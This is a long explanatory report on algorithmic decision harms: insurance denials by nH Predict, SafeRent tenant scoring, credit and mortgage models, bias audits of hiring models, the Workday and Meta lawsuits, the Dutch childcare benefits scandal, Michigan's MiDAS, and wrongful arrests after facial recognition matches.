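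The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who didn't follow its estimates. Potter cites internal documents, first reported by the health news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected length. If managers enforced this target for each patient, they would have turned a forecast into a limit on care. A typical stay is too short for many of the patients it is based on, and past stays also reflect what insurers were willing to pay for. Length of stay would then be a proxy for need, much as cost was.

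UnitedHealth Group describes a far more modest tool in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), where it says nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. It says only about 122 physicians can refuse care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. But the company concedes in the same filing that coordinators use the program to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay. The program could therefore influence who faces a possible refusal, and when, even if a doctor makes every refusal.

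The most quoted number in the case, a "90% error rate", comes from the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023). Potter explains that it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know whether the other 99,800 denials were right. The true share of wrong denials could be almost anything, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth disputes the figures.

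Better figures exist for private Medicare plans as a whole, which refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to Potter. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. At least 300,000 refusals were therefore overturned, but this figure includes decisions made by people as well as any that software influenced.

The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is the strongest public evidence of a change, but it cannot separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth's staff, rules and incentives, which arrived at the same time.

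The courts have settled very little of this. Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the other two proceed even though no plaintiff had completed the four-stage appeals process. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that neared the final stage so that no case reached a judge. A court must treat such allegations as true at that point in a lawsuit, so the ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth did these things.

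The two surviving claims concern a sentence in the insurance documents promising that clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care. A jury could find that UnitedHealth broke this promise without deciding whether a particular patient needed more days of care. The plaintiffs' theory of loss is similarly narrow. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes, as one measure, the extra premium that customers paid for a human review they did not get.

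In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict was designed and used, including those of the company's internal AI review board, but not the source code or data. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the same judge allowed the company to amend its answer. The company wanted to add the defence that customers cannot challenge prices filed with a regulator. No court had by then approved a class action or decided whether nH Predict determines coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class status and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip because the judge has asked both sides to propose extensions. Carol Clemens and William Hull were suing in their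 own names in February 2026, but by September their estates represented them.

### A tenant score that left out the rent subsidy

Landlords in the United States often pay a screening company to assess applicants. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. The service included a score from SafeRent Solutions. Louis and others sued in 2022, alleging that the scores discriminated by race and source of income.

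The plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, says that the score took no account of housing vouchers and that landlords could not adjust it. A voucher is a public subsidy paid directly to the landlord, and the firm says it covers more than 73 per cent of the rent on average. At that rate, a tenant in a $2,000 flat would owe at most $540 a month. If the firm is right, an applicant could be rejected for a poor credit history even though most of the rent was guaranteed. The plaintiffs also alleged that Black and Hispanic voucher holders received disproportionately low scores.

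The court largely refused to dismiss the case in July 2023, according to *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* from the National Consumer Law Center, whose lawyers also represented the plaintiffs. The parties settled for $2.275 million, and a judge gave final approval on 20 November 2024. SafeRent admitted no fault and maintains that its scores comply with the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) recognises classes of affected renters only for the settlement. So no court has found that the score discriminated, and no published audit comparable to the study of the health score has tested whether it did.

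For five years, the settlement bars SafeRent from including its score, or any recommendation based on it, in reports on voucher holders, and landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not currently have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). This ends the disputed use of the score but does not fix the model. A score that accounted for the voucher subsidy might have helped some of the same applicants.

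### Credit scores and thin files

A lender's score can also be unreliable because it is based on too little data. Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), compared American credit scores with later defaults and found that the scores were less reliable for low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because their credit files were thin. When someone has had few loans, a model cannot easily distinguish a dependable borrower from a risky one, so dependable people receive middling scores and lenders turn some of them away. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups. A better formula alone would not achieve this, because the records lack the necessary information.

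Language models bring back racial discrimination that conventional scoring had partly suppressed by excluding race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues varied the applicant's stated race and credit score in real mortgage applications, then asked models from three leading companies whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. In the main tests, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher, on a scale of 300 to 850, to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant.

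Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the difference in interest rates. The experiment identifies a potential harm, but no real applicant lost a loan, and the models are now several generations old. It also stated applicants' race outright, which a lender would normally avoid. A model in use might instead infer race from a name or an address, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same instruction would work then.

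### How human decisions compare

Defenders of scores point out that people made these decisions before software did, and often made them badly. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated that discrimination accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between New York City judges' release rates for white and Black defendants. A score is at least easier to inspect and correct. Changing what the health score was trained to predict removed most of its bias in tests on stored records, and nobody knows a comparable way to correct the decisions of several hundred judges.

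Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known case for prediction in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model on New York City arrests between 2008 and 2013 to predict which defendants would miss their court dates if released. Comparing the model with judges was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. To get around this, the team used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are stricter than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because those defendants' behaviour was on record. They then used the model to choose the riskiest of them to "jail" until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results with that judge's.

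Using the model could cut missed court dates by an estimated 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by an estimated 41.9 per cent without more missed dates. Either way, it could also reduce racial disparities. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, so they made mistakes in clear cases as well as close ones.

These gains are large and the method is careful, but they come from a simulation in which every judge follows the model. In practice, a judge sees the score and then decides. Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score since 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that releases there rose only slightly, and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial increased.

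The scores that courts use are also cruder than the one in the study. A widely used American tool, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge its recommendations in randomly chosen cases and withheld them in the rest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the tool alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made without it. Results from one county may not hold in every court, but a randomised trial of a tool in use is better evidence about deployment than a simulation of a stronger tool.

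The comparison between scores and human decisions is even less informative outside the courts. Whether a defendant appears in court is a fairly clear outcome, and random assignment of judges let the researchers estimate whether detained defendants would have appeared if released. Insurers seldom learn whether a patient they refused would have recovered faster with another week of care, and landlords don't find out whether a rejected applicant would have paid. Without that information, a company can show that its score is cheaper or more consistent than its staff, but not that it makes fewer mistakes about the people it turns away.

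## How do AI systems harm job applicants and workers?

Employers rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so screening tools learn from the people whom employers hired or recruiters picked in the past. These tools can therefore reproduce old prejudices along with useful patterns. Software also measures workers' output, sets their pay and helps managers choose whom to dismiss.

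### How screening software ranks applicants

An opening at a large company can attract thousands of applications. Screening software turns each one into data, such as job titles, skills, dates and test answers. A model compares these with the job description, or with data about employees whom the company considers good, and calculates a score. Recruiters then look only at applicants above a cutoff, or read down the ranked list until they have enough candidates, so they may never open an application that scores badly.

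Some bias in hiring tools comes from their training data. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Removing race and sex from the data is not enough to prevent bias, because a name or postcode can indicate them, and a gap in employment may reflect illness or childcare.

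Language models learn associations about social groups from their training text, and later training by their developers can weaken or reverse them. Models may also have preferences unrelated to social groups. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports one that is independent of the candidate's quality, so an applicant could lose out for using a chatbot other than the favored ones.

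### When only the name changes

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious applications that are equivalent except for the name. In one American experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, employers called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Researchers now run the same test on language models.

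Wilson and Caliskan, in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), tested three models that convert texts into numbers so that a computer can measure their similarity. They put different names on more than 500 real CVs and measured how closely each CV matched job descriptions in nine occupations. White-associated names were favoured in 85 per cent of the tests and women's names in 11 per cent. These percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they show that the preference was consistent but not how many applicants would have lost an interview.

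Newer audits have found more mixed results. An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but Black men lower scores. At a typical cutoff, the differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

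In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job advertisements. For each advertisement, they created four pairs of candidates with the same education and work history but different names, and told the model to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. The only model from 2023 favoured white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results could be due to chance, given how many models the team tested.

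| Model | Released | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.1 in favour of white names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | No clear gap | 5.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias overcorrected at first and then improved. This is plausible, but their evidence for a change over time depends heavily on one old model. They also used a single prompt and turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it, so an employer with a different setup might get different results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the design of such an audit can affect its results about as much as the demographic bias it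 is meant to measure.

It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a language model will favour white men, or that it will treat everyone equally. If a model rejects someone because their name sounds white or male, that person suffers the same kind of allocative harm as anyone else it rejects for their name. An employer can find out which groups its own system favours only by testing it with the prompt and cutoff used in practice.

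### Whether recruiters correct a biased recommendation

Many companies say that a person makes the final decision. This protects applicants only if that person notices a bad recommendation and overrules it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with advice from a simulated AI system. Participants who received no advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system was made to prefer one race, participants favoured the candidates it preferred up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, so professional recruiters might be less swayed by biased advice.

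Even experienced recruiters may accept an AI's output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Those with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort.

Evidence from a working recruitment service is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there see a list of recommended candidates for each vacancy, which they can use, ignore or add to with their own searches. The researchers compared how likely women and men in the CV database were to reach each stage.

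| Group of candidates | Women's chance as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| Top recommendations, before any human choice | 70% |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the recommended list | 79% |
| People whom recruiters contacted after ignoring the list | 81% |
| Everyone whom recruiters contacted after using the list | 85% |

Recruiters corrected part of the imbalance in the recommendations. It is less certain that using the list led to fairer results than ignoring it, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for, often based on the industry or how hard the search was. The figures also compare candidates with everyone in the database, not just with people qualified for the job, so some of the gap may come from the mix of vacancies. Jobindex hides names and photographs from recruiters, so it is unclear how they made the lists more balanced. But they had to search for candidates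 and assess them, whereas participants in the online experiment could just accept the advice.

### One screening system, many employers

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, about 0.1 per cent of applicants (0.5^10) will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same ranking and cutoff, they will reject the same people, so 50 per cent of applicants will be rejected by all ten. Each employer is equally selective in both cases, so an audit of one employer would miss the difference.

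Researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture when many employers use the same hiring algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was turned down by one employer after another. Behm eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured the effect in practice using records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and ability to plan. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model scored every applicant between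 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

Most employers had their own models, so the overlap was much weaker than in the example of the ten employers. Even so, 10 per cent of people who applied for four positions got no recommendation. The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average, so if each had done so independently, that share would have been roughly 3 per cent. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation.

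When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its screening models, each applicant passed at least 52. But researchers calculated that people who applied to a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring their risk of failing every screen below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues found no such clustering of rejections in the earlier experiment with 83,000 applications, and they suggest that clustering may be distinctive to centralised screening. The comparison is weak because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally attractive. Real applicants differ, so ten independent recruiters might also agree that some of them are unsuitable. The records show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering is unfair.

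In the same data, combining employers can hide racial gaps. American regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, which easily passes this test. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6 per cent failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before use. About 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race, so the true number of failing positions may be higher.

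Researchers disagree about whether it is harmful overall for employers to share a hiring algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that employers can hire weaker staff when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their separate judgements. If the algorithm undervalues someone, every employer passes them over, whereas with separate judgements another employer might notice them. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a different model, in which sharing hurts employers but can make applicants better off on average. Even with an average gain, some applicants may be rejected by every employer. Creel and Hellman, whose argument is summarised in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), consider such exclusion unfair even when the algorithm is highly accurate.

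### Mobley v. Workday

A major American lawsuit over hiring software concerns Workday, whose products many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs, and that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

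Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law covered it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleges, they had given it the task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, a figure that includes rejections in which AI played no part.

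Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer parts of the lawsuit. She held that California's discrimination laws can apply to people outside the state who seek jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly.

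All these rulings concern which claims may go forward. The case was still pending in August 2026, and no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates or caused any particular rejection. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools consider only qualifications and make no hiring decisions. Even if the tools ignore race, age and disability, they could still produce unequal results, as the pymetrics records show. To prove their case, the plaintiffs will need comparable records from Workday.

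### The Meta layoffs

Workers who lose a job face a similar problem of proof. Twenty-six employees whom Meta had selected for dismissal sued the company in July 2026, alleging that it had ranked staff partly on data from keystrokes, screen activity and AI tool use. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. Someone on leave types nothing and uses no AI tools, so a system that failed to allow for this would record the absence as poor performance. The employees argue that such a system also disadvantages women because they take more leave for pregnancy and care, according to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue* (2026).

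Meta says that people made the layoff decisions. Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that one of the company's personnel directors swore that managers had used neutral criteria, including past performance ratings, job level and skills. If AI tools contributed to performance reviews, as the employees allege, managers could have made every selection and still relied on ratings that the software had lowered.

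Judge William Orrick refused to halt the dismissals. He found that the case raised serious questions but that the employees had not shown they were likely to win, because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". He asked for more information about four employees on work visas, who had 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country.

According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026), the employees had also signed agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, as most American workers have. Arbitration is confidential, so if one worker obtains proof that a system discriminates, colleagues may never see it. The small number of successful lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that such systems are fair.

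It is often just as hard to tell whether AI caused a job to disappear. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that American employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025. This figure relies on employers' own explanations, and a company may cite AI rather than admit that it hired too many people or needs to save money. Other employers may not mention AI, and the count omits jobs that they never advertise. A company can also cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work, before AI is able to. Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026) reports that Meta explored shrinking some teams by up to 60 per cent and giving much of their work to AI agents, but that staff revolted and productivity was disappointing.

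### Pay, monitoring and dismissal by algorithm

Ride-hailing and delivery companies use algorithms for management tasks such as assigning jobs and setting pay. Gig workers on Reddit complain that their pay is unpredictable and unfair, and trip records from British drivers support these complaints. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers, before and after the company introduced a system that varies fares and pay from trip to trip. Afterwards, drivers earned less per hour and spent more time waiting, their pay became harder to predict, and differences between drivers grew. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 per cent.

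The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and a comparison over time cannot separate the algorithm's effects from those of other changes, such as a rise in the number of drivers. But Uber's larger share of each fare is harder to attribute to the market, because Uber sets that share.

Warehouse software can track how fast each person works and how long they pause. Gutelius and Pinto surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers for *Pain Points* (2023). Forty-one per cent said they had been injured at work, and 69 per cent said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. Workers who felt more closely monitored reported more injuries and exhaustion. The survey does not establish that monitoring caused the injuries and exhaustion, since the fastest-paced jobs may have both more monitoring and more injuries, and injured workers may have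 been more likely to respond.

Monitoring can also lead directly to dismissal. In 2019 The Verge published documents showing that Amazon had fired about 300 workers at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for low productivity. Amazon's system tracked each worker's work rate and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, although Amazon said supervisors could override it.

Incident databases give little indication of how common such cases are. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the AI Incident Database and classified 286 of 1,256 incidents as having happened at work. But that category includes any use of AI for a work task, such as a lawyer citing invented cases, so the figure isn't a count of workers harmed by AI.

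European drivers have had more success than Meta's employees in finding out how a company made decisions about them, because data protection law gives people rights over fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the claims of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found this review little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain how it had reached the decisions.

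## What happens when an AI system flags the wrong person?

Like many AI systems, Uber's fraud detection searches a large population for a small number of targets. Welfare agencies use such systems to look for false claims, police forces to find a face caught on video, and armed forces to locate enemy positions. A system of this kind can be accurate by most ordinary standards and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

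### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a welfare agency screens 100,000 claimants, of whom 1 per cent are committing fraud. Its detector flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claimants and clears 95 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Cleared | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

Of the 5,850 people flagged, 4,950 (85 per cent) are innocent. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to one, so even a small share of them is a large group. If 10 per cent of claimants were committing fraud, the same detector would flag 9,000 of them and 4,500 honest people, and only a third of the flags would be wrong. To judge how far to trust a flag, an agency therefore needs both the detector's error rates and the rate of fraud among claimants, and it seldom knows the rate of fraud.

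A second check can clear most of the people wrongly flagged. If an official reviewed the 5,850 flagged people as accurately as the detector, and made mistakes unrelated to the detector's, about 810 guilty and 250 honest people would remain under suspicion. The share of suspects who were innocent would fall from 85 to 23 per cent, but it would stay at 85 per cent if the official accepted every flag.

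### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to decide which applications to examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, then scored new ones for their risk of inaccuracy. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why an application had scored so high.

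The model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input and gave foreigners higher risk scores, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax office was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Leaving nationality out might not have solved the problem, since a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam later piloted did not use nationality and still produced unequal errors.

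The model was only one way parents came under suspicion. Investigators also pursued every parent who used a particular childcare agency, on the working assumption, made before they opened any individual file, that about 80 per cent of them were guilty.

The rules that applied after a check ruined parents, most of whom would otherwise have faced only some paperwork. Parents had to prove their entitlement with contracts, invoices and evidence that they had paid their own share of the fees. Under an "all or nothing" rule, a parent who could not account for a small part of the costs lost the whole allowance. Someone who had received €12,000 and could not document a payment of €200 might owe the full €12,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this approach until October 2019. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* covers this change.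 The tax office also labelled some parents as grossly negligent or deliberately dishonest, which barred them from repaying in instalments.

DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes marriages that broke up and families who lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. It is less clear how many of these removals the scandal caused. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the tax office's actions had made child protection measures more likely. The Dutch government nevertheless accepts in *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025) that the children suffered from both the unfair claims and their time in care.

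A parliamentary inquiry found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, as DutchNews.nl (2020) reported. The government resigned in January 2021.

### Compensation for Dutch parents

The state has assessed all the roughly 69,000 people who applied for compensation. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000.

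Parents who lost more than that can claim further damages, but about 9,000 were waiting for a commission that could handle some 900 cases a year. To avoid a ten-year queue, the ministry is steering them towards two faster routes that pay standard amounts, and it wants to finish by the end of 2027. But Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the more popular route was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675.

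The number of victims is disputed. Seven people close to the scheme told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains that these parents qualified because the tax office had supposedly stopped their allowance without first sending a letter. Government auditors have since confirmed records showing that many letters were sent. The ministry replied that it couldn't reach a sound figure without reassessing every file. If NRC's sources are right, the true number is below 24,000, which is still a large number of people to accuse wrongly.

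The scheme's designers had chosen to believe parents who said they had received no letter. After years in which the tax office treated honest parents as cheats, the designers preferred to pay some people who were owed nothing. Like any change of threshold, their choice reduced one kind of error (refusing parents who were owed money) and increased the other (paying parents who were not).

Claims on behalf of children are less advanced. In September 2026 victims learned that a promised review of all child-removal files would not go ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). On 25 November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), three members of parliament asked the government about the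 ruling.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In the Netherlands, an official was involved before the model's output led to an accusation, but Michigan's unemployment agency largely skipped this step. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared benefit claims with employers' records. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months. Someone who earned a full wage in January, then lost the job and claimed benefits in March, could then appear to have been paid while unemployed.

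MiDAS sent the people it flagged a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within about ten days, it recorded them as having committed fraud. State law allowed a penalty of four times the disputed benefits, and the agency collected the money by seizing wages and tax refunds.

*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports the results of a state review of cases from the system's first two years. Of 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS made with no human involvement, 85 per cent were wrong. Staff took some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 per cent of those findings were wrong. The comparison suggests that staff caught some of the errors but missed a great many, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

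| Step | Netherlands | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to suspect | A risk model, and investigators who targeted whole childcare agencies | Software that compared claims with employers' records |
| Deciding that someone had broken the rules | Officials | Software alone in about 40,000 cases |
| Setting the penalty | Rules requiring full repayment, which judges upheld | A state law allowing fines of four times the sum |
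| Proving the case | Parents had to show that they were entitled | Silence counted as guilt |

In both places, a more accurate model would have reduced the number of people accused. It would not have helped the parent with the missing €200 receipt, because the rule requiring full repayment applied to anyone who was checked. In Michigan the software caused more of the harm, but officials had chosen to treat an unanswered message as proof. The state later repaid about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

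### How a face search works

Police use face recognition to identify an unknown person, usually someone in a still from a security camera. The software turns the person's face into a list of numbers, calculated so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. It then compares this list with the list for every photograph in a database of mugshots or driving licences, and ranks the photographs by similarity.

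Some searches return only candidates above a similarity threshold. Others always return a fixed number of candidates, so if the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

The risk of a false match also grows with the size of the database. If photographs of two strangers matched once in every million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs would produce ten false matches on average.

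Early tests found large differences in error rates between groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament to test three commercial programs that guess a person's sex. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Identifying people is a different task, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found related problems in 2019 when it tested 189 identification algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. Many confused two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were African or East Asian as when they were Eastern European. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller gaps.

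Those figures are now out of date. In NIST's continuing tests, the best algorithms of 2025 missed well under 1 per cent of the people they searched for among 1.6 million mugshots. At the same setting, about three of every 1,000 searches for someone not in the database gave a false match. But mugshots are posed and well lit, whereas a detective may have a blurred frame from a shop's ceiling camera and software bought years ago.

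Software that police use can perform much worse. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the algorithm that searched the country's police database. At one setting, it gave false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 per cent.

A higher threshold largely removed these gaps. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had ordered the increase. They reversed the order after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56 to 14 per cent.

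### From a candidate to an arrest

An analyst usually picks the most convincing candidate and passes the name to a detective. Under most American police policies, the name is only a lead, so the detective is supposed to look for separate evidence, such as phone records or an alibi. A common shortcut is to show a witness a line-up that includes the candidate's photograph.

An eyewitness identification is much weaker confirmation of a software match than it looks. The software chose the candidate for resembling the culprit, so a witness may pick the same person for the same reason. The judge who signs the warrant sees what seem to be two separate pieces of evidence, but both largely reflect the same resemblance.

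Robert Williams was the first person publicly known to have been wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. In January 2020 Detroit police handcuffed Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and young daughters over watches stolen from a shop. A face search had turned up his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft picked him out of a line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. The city also agreed to review its earlier cases.

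Other departments have made similar mistakes since. In July 2025, US marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had wanted her, and she spent six months in jail. Her lawsuit alleges that the Fargo police treated an uncorroborated face match as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

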